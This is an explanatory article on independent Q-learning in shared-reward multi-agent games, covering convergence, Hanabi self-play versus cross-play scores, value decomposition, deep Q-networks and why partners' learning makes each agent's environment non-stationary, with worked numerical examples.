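# Independent Q-learning with several agents: why it works with training partners and fails with unfamiliar ones

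## Q-learning, shared rewards and partners

Independent Q-learning is a method for training several artificial agents at once. Each agent learns from its own experience how good its actions are, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Agents that learn together often become excellent teammates, yet the same agents can fail with an unfamiliar partner who plays just as well. A closely related method shows this problem in the card game Hanabi, where a team can score at most 25 points. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced this method, which adds up the players' value estimates during training, whereas independent Q-learning keeps them separate. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents with it, and these averaged 23.97 points with their training partners. When the researchers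 paired the same agents across training runs that differed in random seed, network architecture or both, the average fell to 2.52.

### One agent in a fixed environment

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The current state includes everything from the past that is relevant to what happens next. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action or a probability for each action.

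Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a Mars rover returning to base. From the start it can go right, down a steep slope, with an even chance of reaching the base (reward +10) or crashing (−10). Or it can go left and take a longer route past site A and then site B. The first two legs each give a reward of −1 if the rover completes them, but it gets stuck with probability 0.1 on the first and 0.2 on the second, which ends the trip with a reward of −3. The last leg is safe and gives a reward of +10.

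The better route depends on how much later rewards count. The agent maximises the expected value of the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. We can read 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends after any given step, for instance because the rover's battery dies. With γ = 0.95, the long way is worth 4.1 and the slope is worth 0. With γ = 0.5, the +10 at the end of the long way is discounted so heavily that the slope is better.

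Someone who knew all these probabilities could calculate the best policy directly. Q-learning is for an agent that does not know them. It keeps a table with one number, Q(s,a), for each state s and action a: its current estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, in which the agent receives reward r and arrives in state s', it changes one entry:

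Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

The maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. The sum r + γ max Q(s',a') is the target, a new estimate that adds the observed reward r to the table's discounted estimate of future reward from s'. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the target.

Suppose the rover is at site A, its entry for going right is 2, its best entry at site B is 10, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.95. It goes right and reaches B, with a reward of −1. The target is −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5, which is 6.5 above the old entry, so the entry rises by a tenth of that, to 2.65. If the rover had got stuck instead, there would have been no future value to add, so the target would have been −3 and the entry would have dropped to 1.5. Over many trips, the rover reaches B 80% of the time and gets stuck 20% of the time, so the increases and decreases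 balance when the entry is 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × (−3) = 6.2. Albrecht and colleagues calculate the same value for site A from full knowledge of the problem.

For a single agent this process provably ends in the right place. The version of the theorem in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, discounting and bounded rewards. It has two further conditions:

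- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

Under these conditions the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1, and the agent then only needs to choose the action with the highest entry. The infinite sum lets the learner move as far as it needs to from a bad initial guess, while the finite sum of squares makes the steps shrink fast enough for the noise of individual trips to die away. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that the infinite sum already requires infinitely many visits. A learning rate of 1/k at the kth visit meets both requirements. Practitioners often prefer a constant rate, such as 0.1, which does not meet both, because rates that satisfy the theorem can make learning slow.

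The table can also settle at only one set of values. If we replace every entry in two different tables with its expected target, the largest difference between the tables shrinks to at most γ times its previous size, so the two tables cannot both stay unchanged. But this argument assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards stay fixed. The rover's entry for site A settles at 6.2 because the risk of getting stuck is 0.2 on every trip. When other agents are learning in the same environment, that risk is not guaranteed to stay constant.

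### Trying actions that look worse

An agent that always took the action with the highest entry could miss a better one forever. The simplest remedy is ε-greedy exploration. With probability ε the agent picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest entry. If there are |A| actions and no ties, the highest-entry action has probability 1 − ε + ε/|A| and each of the others has probability ε/|A|. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the higher-entry action 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, however low the other's entry is.

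Boltzmann exploration takes the size of the difference into account. The probability of action a in state s is

exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all actions b, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. If two actions have values 2 and 1, the better one gets about 73% at τ = 1, about 52% at τ = 10, and nearly everything at τ = 0.1. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, use the same formula for a different purpose, to define the policy that their agents end up with.

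Learners usually explore a lot at first and less as training goes on. A single agent using Q-learning can choose its actions in any way, as long as the conditions of the theorem hold. It learns the values of the best policy even while it behaves erratically.

### Several agents with one reward

In a shared-reward game all agents receive the same reward, so their interests never conflict. What makes such games hard is that the agents must act separately, and usually on different information. The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a tuple:

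⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩

I is the set of agents, S the set of states, and Aᵢ the set of actions of agent i. At each step, every agent chooses an action, and these actions form the joint action **a**. T(s, **a**, s') is the probability that the state then changes from s to s', and R(s, **a**) is the single reward for the whole team. Each agent i then receives its own observation from the set Oᵢ, and the function O gives the probability of each combination of observations. H is the number of steps in an episode, and γ is the discount factor.

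No agent sees the state itself. What it has instead is its action-observation history, the record of everything it has done and seen so far in the episode:

hᵢ = (aᵢ,₀, oᵢ,₀, …, aᵢ,ₜ₋₁, oᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

A policy for agent i maps such histories to actions, and a joint policy is one policy for each agent. The Q-learning update is the same, with the history h in place of the state s. In all but tiny games, there are too many histories to store in a table, so a neural network estimates the values. The convergence theorem for tables then no longer applies.

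Even small problems can have a very large number of joint policies. In Amato's count, two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, and an episode lasts four steps. Each agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different observation histories, which allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 deterministic policies. Together, the two agents have more than a billion possible joint policies.

Hanabi is a shared-reward game for two to five players. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge*, which also sets out the rules. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for each card in the stacks, so the maximum is 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card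 or plays one. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand and uses one of the team's eight information tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three scores zero. Even with recovered tokens, a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to name both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it wants to play. Good players therefore also read meaning into a partner's choice of hint, which works only if both read it the same way.

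Overcooked is a video game in which cooks share a small kitchen. In the version researchers use, two cooks fetch ingredients, cook soup and deliver it for a shared reward. Both players can see the whole kitchen, so the hard part is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

### Equilibrium

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. For example, suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and both receive 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they collide. "Both keep left" is an equilibrium, and so is "both keep right". If one driver keeps left and the other keeps right, they will collide, even though each strategy earns the full reward with a matching partner.

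Bard and colleagues contrast this with two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess or two-player poker. Equilibria in those games are interchangeable, so the two players can follow different ones and neither does worse. Finding any equilibrium therefore gives a player a guarantee against every opponent. Shared-reward games offer no such guarantee, and their equilibria can be poor. In one Hanabi equilibrium, players neither try to inform one another nor pay attention to hints. A player who started sending signals alone would gain nothing, because nobody would respond.

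### Scores with partners and with strangers

The usual way to train a team is self-play. *Towards Few-Shot Coordination* (Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes this as training agents with copies of themselves. Here the term also covers training with a fixed group of fellow learners. The self-play score (SP) is the team's average return when agents play with their training partners. Cross-play (XP) pairs agents from separate training runs and has them play without further learning.

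Write J(x, y) for the expected return when policy x plays in the first seat and policy y in the second. If run A has produced the policies A₁ and A₂ for the two seats, and run B the policies B₁ and B₂, then

SP(A) = J(A₁, A₂)

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

The average over both seatings matters because the first and second player may have different jobs. With more than two runs, researchers arrange the results in a cross-play matrix. Here is an invented one for four runs in Hanabi:

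| First seat | A in second seat | B in second seat | C in second seat | D in second seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 2 | 21 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 23 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 23 | 3 | 24 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | 23 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the games with training partners. Its mean, 23.5, is the SP score. The other twelve cells hold the games between agents that did not train together, and their mean, 6, is the XP score. The gap to explain is the difference of 17.5. No pair actually scores the mean of 6, because XP(A, C) = 22 and every other pairing scores 5 or less. A plausible explanation is that A and C learned compatible habits by chance, while B and D each learned different ones.

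Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, found that XP scores from real experiments also tend to cluster around several values, so a handful of runs can be misleading. A weak run also lowers every score in its row and column of the matrix. A low XP score indicates a failure to coordinate only if the agents are competent, so the researchers discarded versions of their agents with poor SP scores.

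Runs of the same program with different seeds may be too similar to represent unfamiliar partners. Wolski and colleagues also varied the details of the program, and the average XP score barely changed, from 4.89 within one version to 4.85 across versions. However, they tested only one game and one training method, so it is unclear whether the result holds for Q-learning. Partners trained by an entirely different method, or people, may be harder still to play with. The goal of playing well with an independently trained partner from the first game, without practicing together, is called zero-shot coordination. Hu and colleagues, who introduced the term in their 2020 paper, treat XP as a first test that is easy to run, because agents that cannot cope with another run of their own training method are unlikely to cope with a human.

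## How independent Q-learning works

Independent Q-learning (IQL) uses the single-agent method unchanged. The other agents' actions affect a learner through its reward and next observation.

### The algorithm for one agent

Amato sets out the algorithm for agent i in a game with H steps per episode. Before training, the programmer picks a learning rate α and an exploration rate ε, and fills the agent's table Qᵢ with starting values, for instance zeros. Every episode begins with an empty history hᵢ. At each step:

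1. Agent i looks up its entries for hᵢ and chooses an action aᵢ by the ε-greedy rule.
2. The other agents choose their actions in the same way. The environment moves to a new state, which depends on all the actions together.
3. Agent i receives the team's reward r and its own observation oᵢ.
4. It adds its action and observation to the history, which gives hᵢ'.
5. It updates one entry of its table:

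Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α[r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ', aᵢ') − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)]

The new history then becomes the current one, and the agent repeats these steps until the episode ends. The update does not include the other agents' actions or observations.

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) gives an example of this. Agent 1 chooses between actions a₀ and a₁ while agent 2 chooses between b₀ and b₁. The team receives 10 for a₀ with b₀ or a₁ with b₁, and 0 otherwise, and the game ends. Suppose agent 1's entry for a₀ is 5 and α is 0.1. If agent 1 plays a₀ and its partner plays b₀, the entry rises to 5.5. If the partner plays b₁, the entry falls to 4.5. The learner can't distinguish its partner's choice of the other action from bad luck, such as the rover getting stuck.

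### What the values measure

Over many games, the entry for each action ends up near that action's average reward. If the partner plays b₀ with a fixed probability p, the average is 10p for a₀ and 10(1 − p) for a₁. With a partner who chooses at random, both entries end up near 5, as Claus and Boutilier point out. With a partner who plays b₀ 90% of the time, the entries end up near 9 and 1.

In longer games the average also covers what the other agents have seen. Amato writes the value that agent i learns as

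Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = Σ P̂(**h**, **a** | hᵢ, aᵢ) [r + γ Σ P̂(oᵢ | **h**, **a**) max Qᵢ(hᵢ', aᵢ')]

Here **h** is the joint history, meaning the histories of all the agents, and **a** is the joint action. The first sum runs over every combination of **h** and **a** that includes agent i's history hᵢ and action aᵢ. P̂ is a frequency in the training data. The first P̂ is the share of cases in which the team had histories **h** and took actions **a**, among all cases in which agent i had history hᵢ and took action aᵢ. The second sum runs over the observations that agent i might receive next.

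Suppose a Hanabi agent is told that one of its cards is red and considers playing it. The agent's learned value for this move depends on how often such cards were playable in training. If its training partner gave this hint almost only for playable cards, the value is high. With a partner who hints at red cards for some other reason, the move would be bad, but the learned value would still be high because the agent stores a single number for the action and no record of which partner behaviour produced it.

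If the other agents never changed, agent i would face an ordinary single-agent problem in which the state of the game and the other agents' histories are hidden. Q-learning would then search for the best response to those particular partners. In practice the partners are learning too, so the frequencies in the formula shift during training and the single-agent convergence guarantee no longer applies.

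### Hunters and prey

*A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces IQL to Ming Tan's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents* (1993). Tan tested whether agents that share information do better than the same number of independent learners. Simulated hunters chased randomly moving prey on a 10 by 10 grid. Each hunter could move up, down, left or right. It observed the relative position of the nearest prey within a limited field of view, or a default signal if no prey was in range. Hunters received a reward for each capture they took part in and a penalty for each move without a capture.

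In one case study, the hunters shared what they saw. Tan began with a single hunter and a scout that moved at random, could not capture anything and reported the prey it saw. The hunter used the scout's report when it had no prey in view, and it generally needed fewer steps with the scout. Two hunters that scouted for each other also did better than two independent hunters, provided they could see far enough. With the shortest field of view, sharing slowed training because a hunter could not stay close to a prey long enough for the other to learn to catch up.

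Another case study looked at sharing what the hunters had learned. Here each hunter could capture prey alone. Tan tried three arrangements:

- Both hunters used and updated the same table.
- Each kept its own table, and they averaged the two every 10, 50 or 200 steps.
- After a capture, the successful hunter sent the whole episode to the other, which replayed it to update its own table.

All of them sped up learning, and there was no conclusive evidence that one was better than the others. Episodes from an expert hunter, which always took the shortest path to the prey, helped even more. But the independent hunters eventually reached the same level of performance, so for a task that one agent can do alone, learning independently only took longer.

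The independent hunters did fall behind for good when a capture took two hunters, both on the prey's cell or next to it. With two prey on the grid, each independent hunter tended to learn to approach a prey directly. This worked only if both happened to chase the same one, so their performance kept fluctuating. Tan then let the hunters observe each other's relative position as well. This made the table much larger and slowed the start of training, but these hunters soon overtook the independent ones. Hunters that also shared their sightings started even more slowly but ended up best. The independent hunters did worse even with only one prey, when they had no choice about which to chase. Tan suspected that hunters who could see their partner had learned to herd the prey, although the patterns were hard to analyse.

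By the current definition, the hunters that merely observed their partner were still independent Q-learners, because each kept values for its own actions and treated the other hunter as part of its surroundings. Only the information in their observations had changed. Tan's result for joint captures is therefore evidence that an agent needs to know where its partner is, and much weaker evidence against learning separate values. Tan's hunters also acted on their current observation alone. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses a version in which the values depend on the agent's whole history of observations and actions, so an agent can use what it saw of its partner a few steps earlier.

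### What other methods store

Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with joint-action learners. A joint-action learner observes what the others do and stores a value for every combination of actions. In their matching game, agent 1 would have four entries, which approach 10, 0, 0 and 10, where an independent learner has two. It also counts how often each partner has chosen each action, and treats those frequencies as the partner's strategy. To choose its own action, it calculates an expected value:

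EV(aᵢ) = Σ Q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) Π Pr(aⱼ)

The sum runs over all combinations a₋ᵢ of the other agents' actions, and the product multiplies the estimated probabilities of the individual actions in that combination. If the partner has played b₀ in nine games out of ten, the expected value of a₀ is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. An independent learner arrives at about the same number by averaging its rewards directly. That is why, over 100 runs of Claus and Boutilier's experiment, joint-action learners coordinated only somewhat better than independent learners after the same number of games, despite having more information.

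Separate storage could be more useful if the partner changed. In the matching game, a joint-action learner could keep its four values and revise only its estimate of the partner's strategy, while an independent learner would have to relearn its values. The advantage is less clear in games with several steps, because the value of a joint action then includes the rewards of later steps, which also depend on how the partner plays.

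A central learner goes further and treats the whole team as one agent. It has one table for the joint history and joint action, and applies the usual update to it:

Q(**h**, **a**) ← Q(**h**, **a**) + α[r + γ max Q(**h**', **a**') − Q(**h**, **a**)]

The maximum is now over joint actions, so the learner can pick coordinated actions for all agents. Amato's example is AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II and controls all of its units centrally. Central control works only if a controller can collect every agent's observations during play and send back instructions. In a Dec-POMDP, each agent has only its own history, so it cannot look up the joint entry.

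Value decomposition networks (VDN) use central information in training but not in play. Each agent has its own function Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), as in IQL, and the method assumes that the joint value is roughly their sum:

Q(**h**, **a**) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

The Hanabi agents that did so badly with partners from other training runs learned values in this summed form. Suppose two agents are at the last step of a game, their estimates for the actions they take are 4 and 5, and the team receives 10. In IQL, each agent compares its own estimate with the full reward, so the errors are 6 and 5. VDN compares the sum of the estimates, 9, with the reward, so both agents learn from the same error of 1. After training, each IQL agent's value is an estimate of the team's return, but a single VDN agent's value is not, because only the sum has to be right.

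The sum makes choosing easy because each agent can maximise its own term, but it cannot represent every game. In the matching game, the four individual values would have to add up to 20 to fit the two successful combinations and to 0 to fit the two unsuccessful ones. VDN can still lead to good choices when its values are inaccurate, although Amato reports that more sophisticated ways of combining the values often do better.

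The methods differ greatly in size. For n agents with k actions each, the number of values at any one point in the game is as follows:

| Method | Values | With 5 agents and 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | k per agent | 10 per agent, 50 in total |
| Joint-action learners | kⁿ per agent, plus counts of the others' actions | 100,000 per agent |
| Central learner | kⁿ for the team | 100,000 in total |
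| VDN | k per agent, summed in training | 10 per agent, 50 in total |

The gap in size between an IQL table and a central table widens when agents use histories. In the earlier example of two agents with two actions and two observations each, over four steps, an agent can face 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 action-observation histories, so its IQL table has 85 × 2 = 170 entries. A central table has 17,476 entries, because there are 1 + 16 + 256 + 4,096 = 4,369 joint histories and four joint actions.

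### From tables to neural networks

In larger games, a neural network replaces the table and also gives the agent estimates for histories it has never seen, by generalizing from similar ones.

The standard choice is a deep Q-network, or DQN. The network has adjustable parameters θ, and it outputs values for all the agent's actions at once. Training reduces the squared error

[y − Q(h, a; θ)]², where y = r + γ max Q(h', a'; θ⁻)

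The target y has the same form as before, except that its second term comes from a separate target network with parameters θ⁻, an older copy of the main network that the program refreshes at intervals. Without this copy, every adjustment of θ would immediately shift the target too. The agent also stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of it. When the buffer is full, new experience replaces the oldest.

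*Reinforcement Learning* describes a version for n agents, each with its own network, target network and replay buffer. At every step, each agent stores its history, action, reward and next history, draws a random batch from its buffer and updates its network. The agents interact only through the game. A partner may have changed its behaviour since the agent stored an experience, which complicates learning.

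A plain DQN takes the current state as its input, which no agent in a Dec-POMDP has. Adding recurrent layers solves this by giving the network an internal state, a list of numbers that it updates with every new observation and that serves as a compressed summary of the history. *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses IQL in this form. Training has to go through experience in order, because each internal state depends on the one before. Researchers commonly train on short stretches, such as ten steps, instead of full episodes. But a stretch from the middle of an episode doesn't include the internal state that the agent had built up by then.

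R2D2, short for Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN, was designed to address this problem. It stores the network's internal state with each stretch of experience. During training, it runs the network over the first few steps to update that state, then learns only from the remaining steps. Many copies of the game run in parallel to supply data, and the learner samples stretches with large errors more often. To build IQL on R2D2, each agent uses its own history as input to the recurrent network and the team's reward to compute the target.

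R2D2 also uses double Q-learning, which corrects a bias in the target. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, but errors in the network put them at 6 and 4. The maximum is 6, which is too high. Errors in the other direction do not cancel this out, because the maximum always favours whichever action the network happens to overrate. Double Q-learning splits the job between the two networks:

y = r + γ Q(h', a\*; θ⁻), where a\* is the action with the highest Q(h', a'; θ)

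The main network picks the action and the target network supplies its value. If the target network rates the chosen action at 4.8, the target uses 4.8 instead of 6. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the two networks are related. The values are also still averages over the training partners' behaviour, so even a perfectly accurate estimate can be wrong for another partner.

### One network or several

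Many implementations of IQL give all agents the same network, a technique called parameter sharing. Each agent feeds its own history into the network and acts on the resulting values, and every agent's experience helps train the same parameters. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) uses parameter sharing for all of its independent methods. Tan's hunters with a common table were an early example, and Tan noted that two hunters updating one table make twice as many updates per step.

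Agents that share a network can still behave differently when their histories differ. If their histories are identical, the network gives them identical values, and they will choose the same action apart from random exploration and ties. This is a problem if one should fetch a plate while the other stirs the soup. The usual remedy is to add the agent's number to the input, so that one network can learn different behaviour for each position.

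Whether agents benefit from sharing one set of values depends on how much they need to differ. In *Cooperation and Coordination Between Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Berenji and Vengerov studied agents that pursued short-lived opportunities on a 20 by 20 grid. Sharing helped when each agent had its own grid. When agents competed for the same opportunities on one grid, those that shared values did much worse than independent ones, and Berenji and Vengerov attributed this to a loss of diversity.

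Parameter sharing also makes each agent's training partner a copy of itself, which is self-play in the strict sense. When two agents share one network, both follow the same function Q(h, a; θ), and each update changes both agents. Including an agent number in the input allows them to take different roles, but both roles still come from the same parameters and training run.

Agents with separate networks are, strictly speaking, co-learners rather than copies of each other. They start from different random parameters and learn from different observations, and they can specialise without a number in the input to tell them apart. For example, one cook may always fetch onions while the other always delivers soup. Even a copy of the same agent can then be an unfamiliar partner. Two copies of the first cook might do badly together because both would go for the onions and neither would deliver soup.

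In both arrangements, all the experience comes from games with the training partners. More training improves the estimates of how actions turn out with those partners but gives no information about anyone else. An unfamiliar partner may also lead to histories that never occurred in training. The network still outputs a value for every action after these histories, but training has never corrected those values using actual rewards.

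## Why each learner's environment keeps changing

An independent learner's task changes during training because its partners are learning too, even though the rules of the shared-reward game stay the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

### The task that one agent faces

Suppose for now that every agent sees the full state s. Let a₋ᵢ be a combination of actions by all agents except i, and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) the probability that they choose it. Because the agents act separately, this is the product of their individual probabilities. The game's reward R and transition probability T depend on everyone's actions, but agent i chooses only its own. It therefore experiences an average over what the others do:

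Rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) R(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Tᵢ(s, aᵢ, s') = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, s')

Both sums run over all combinations a₋ᵢ. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *MA2QL*, use these two averages to define the environment in which an independent learner actually learns. R and T never change, but π₋ᵢ appears in both formulas. If the others move from π₋ᵢ to a new policy π'₋ᵢ, agent i's average reward shifts by

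Σ [π'₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) − π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)] R(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

and its transition probabilities shift by the same expression with T in place of R.

In Overcooked, for example, a cook may try to step into a narrow passage. If its partner stands there 10% of the time, the step succeeds 90% of the time. Once the partner has learned a route that puts it in the passage 40% of the time, the step succeeds only 60% of the time, so Tᵢ has changed. If the partner also delivers soup more often, the cook's average reward per step rises, so Rᵢ has changed too.

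Sometimes only one of Tᵢ and Rᵢ changes. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) studies games in which each agent has its own state that the others cannot affect. Tᵢ then stays fixed, but payoffs can still depend on everyone's behaviour, so Rᵢ changes as the others adapt.

More agents usually make the problem worse. Suppose that, between two points in training, each partner independently has a 5% chance of changing its action in a given state. With nine partners, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (Wang, Damani and colleagues, 2022) also describes non-stationarity as growing when independent learners are added. But the size of the problem depends on how many of the other agents affect a given agent. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) studies Q-learning on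 networks and reports convergence with 200 agents, even with little exploration, as long as each agent interacts with only a few others. Earlier work had reported failures at low exploration rates with as few as five agents.

### The premise that fails

The single-agent proof assumes that rewards and transition probabilities stay fixed, so there is one table of correct values to approach. When Rᵢ and Tᵢ change, the correct table changes too, and an agent whose estimates move towards the current table can end up further from the next one. This can happen even if the theorem's other conditions hold.

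A version of the matching game, with actions A and B for both agents and a reward of 1 for a match, shows how quickly values go out of date. The partner has been playing A with probability 0.8, so the learner's entries are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Then the partner's probability of A falls to 0.2, and the correct values swap. With α = 0.1, the expected entry for A after k more updates on A is

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9ᵏ

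which is 0.519 after six updates and 0.487 after seven. It takes longer for the learner to change its behaviour, because it rarely plays B and so rarely finds out that B has improved. If ε is 0.1 and both entries follow their expected paths, B overtakes A after about 22 games, in 21 of which the learner plays A.

A learning rate of 1/k, which meets the theorem's conditions, would do much worse here. The entry for A would be the average of all rewards the learner got from A. After 100 updates at an average of 0.8, it would take another 100 at 0.2 to bring the entry down to 0.5. The shrinking rates that ensure convergence in a fixed environment make a learner slow to adapt to a partner who changes. A learner with a constant rate adapts faster, but its entries keep fluctuating with every win and loss.

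Q-learning's convergence guarantee doesn't apply when a learner's environment keeps changing, but independent Q-learning may still converge. In practice it often does, though Amato describes the conditions under which it converges, and what it converges to, as an open question. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) attributes the convergence seen in practice to the shared reward, which favours actions that are good for the team. This explanation is plausible, but it is not a proof.

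### Why a calendar would not help

A changing environment can still be Markovian in a wider sense that lets the probabilities depend on time. Suppose the partner played A with probability 0.8 for the first thousand games and 0.2 afterwards. Someone who knew this schedule could calculate the chance of a reward from the current state and the game number, without knowing anything else about the past.

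Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat argued in *The World of Independent Learners Is Not Markovian* (2011) that an independent learner's environment is generally not Markovian. A learning partner's policy doesn't change on a fixed schedule. It depends on the partner's experience, which depends on what the first agent did.

Suppose the partner in the matching game also uses Q-learning, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, both its entries are 0.5, and it plays A in the first game. If the learner plays A too, the partner's entry for A rises to 0.55, and the partner plays A in the second game with probability 0.95. If the learner plays B, the partner's entry for A falls to 0.45, and it plays A in the second game with probability 0.05. The chance that A pays off in the second game is therefore 95% or 5%, depending on the learner's action in the first game, even though the state and the number of the game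 are the same in both cases.

The process would become Markovian again if the state included the partner's whole table. But the learner can't see that table, and a partner that used a neural network would have many thousands of parameters instead. The example also shows that one agent's exploration affects its partner's learning, because an agent that tries B at random lowers its partner's estimate of A.

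### Where the change comes from

The most obvious reason a learner's environment changes is that its partner is also learning. The partner's behavior can change abruptly even when its Q-values change gradually, because an ε-greedy agent switches its preferred action as soon as another action's Q-value becomes the highest. In the example, a change of 0.1 in one Q-value lowered the partner's probability of playing A from 0.95 to 0.05.

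The learner's environment also changes when its partner explores less, even if the partner's preference stays the same. A partner that prefers A throughout training plays it with probability 1 − ε/2. If ε falls from 1 to 0.02, that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and so does the correct value of A for the learner.

Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how strong this drift is. They paired agents from separate training runs, so neither agent could have influenced the other, and applied a standard statistical test for influence between two series of actions. Such a test should give a false alarm about 5% of the time. It gave one for 100% of the pairs in a social dilemma, a game that sets individual against group interests, and for 99.95% in a coordination game. The agents had all reduced their exploration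 over time, and this shared trend triggered the false alarms. Leaving out the period of falling exploration lowered the rates to 3.05% and 11.8%.

Some change remained after that period, and the amount seems to depend on how many agents are learning. With one learner in the social dilemma, 95.7% of the action series then passed a stationarity test, compared with 43.7% with four learners. This is what one would expect if learners keep changing one another's tasks, although the test does not identify the cause.

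Even a fixed partner can seem to change if it responds to history that the learner can't see. Suppose the partner in the matching game always repeats the learner's previous action. A learner that plays A 95% of the time, and has no memory of its previous action, gets an average reward of 0.95 from A and 0.05 from B. If it switches to playing B 95% of the time, the two averages swap, even though the partner still follows the same rule. A learner that remembers its previous action sees steady rewards of 1 for repeating that action and 0 for switching. Memory removes this kind of change, which is one reason to give the agents recurrent networks, but it doesn't remove the changes that occur when a partner is learning.

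### Old games in the replay buffer

A replay buffer can mix games played before and after a partner changes its behavior. In the matching game, suppose that half of the stored games on each action date from before the partner's change. In those games, A succeeded 80% of the time and B 20%. In the newer games, A succeeded 20% of the time and B 80%. Both actions average 50% over the whole buffer, so the learner can't tell that B now succeeds four times as often as A.

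If the old games make up a share w of the buffer, the averages are 0.2 + 0.6w for A and 0.8 − 0.6w for B. So a learner that trains on the buffer prefers the wrong action until new games have replaced more than half of the stored ones. In a buffer that holds 100,000 steps and drops the oldest first, that takes 50,000 new steps. Without a buffer, the learner needed about 22 games.

Su and colleagues give an upper limit for the error that old data can cause in the target:

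|y − ỹ| ≤ [(2 − γ)/(1 − γ)] × r_max × D

Here y is the expected target under the partners' current policies, ỹ is the expected target under the mixture of policies in the buffer, and r_max is the largest possible reward. D is the total variation distance between the partners' current behaviour and the buffer's mixture. With two actions, D is the difference in the probability of A. In the matching game, γ is 0 because each game has only one step, and D = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The limit on the error is 0.6, and the actual error is 0.3. With γ = 0.95, the factor in square brackets is 21, so in long games a small change in the partners' behaviour could in principle cause a large error.

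Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested two ways to keep the buffer and correct for its age. One of them uses importance weights. Along with each experience, the program stores the probability with which the other agents chose their actions at the time. When it replays the experience, it multiplies the squared error by

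(probability of those actions under the others' current policies) / (stored probability)

In the matching game, an old game gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 if the partner played A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 if it played B. Among old games where the learner played A, 80% are successes with weight 0.25 and 20% are failures with weight 4. The weighted average is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2, which is the current value of playing A.

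This correction requires access to the other agents' policies during training, so the learners are no longer fully independent. The weights are also exact only if the agents see the full state. As exploration declines and the policies become nearly deterministic, most old experiences get a weight close to zero and a few get a very large one. Foerster and colleagues therefore limited the weights to between 0.01 and 2, which brings back some of the error. In the matching game, this limit would cut the weight of 4 to 2, and the value of A estimated from the old games would be 0.33 instead of 0.2.

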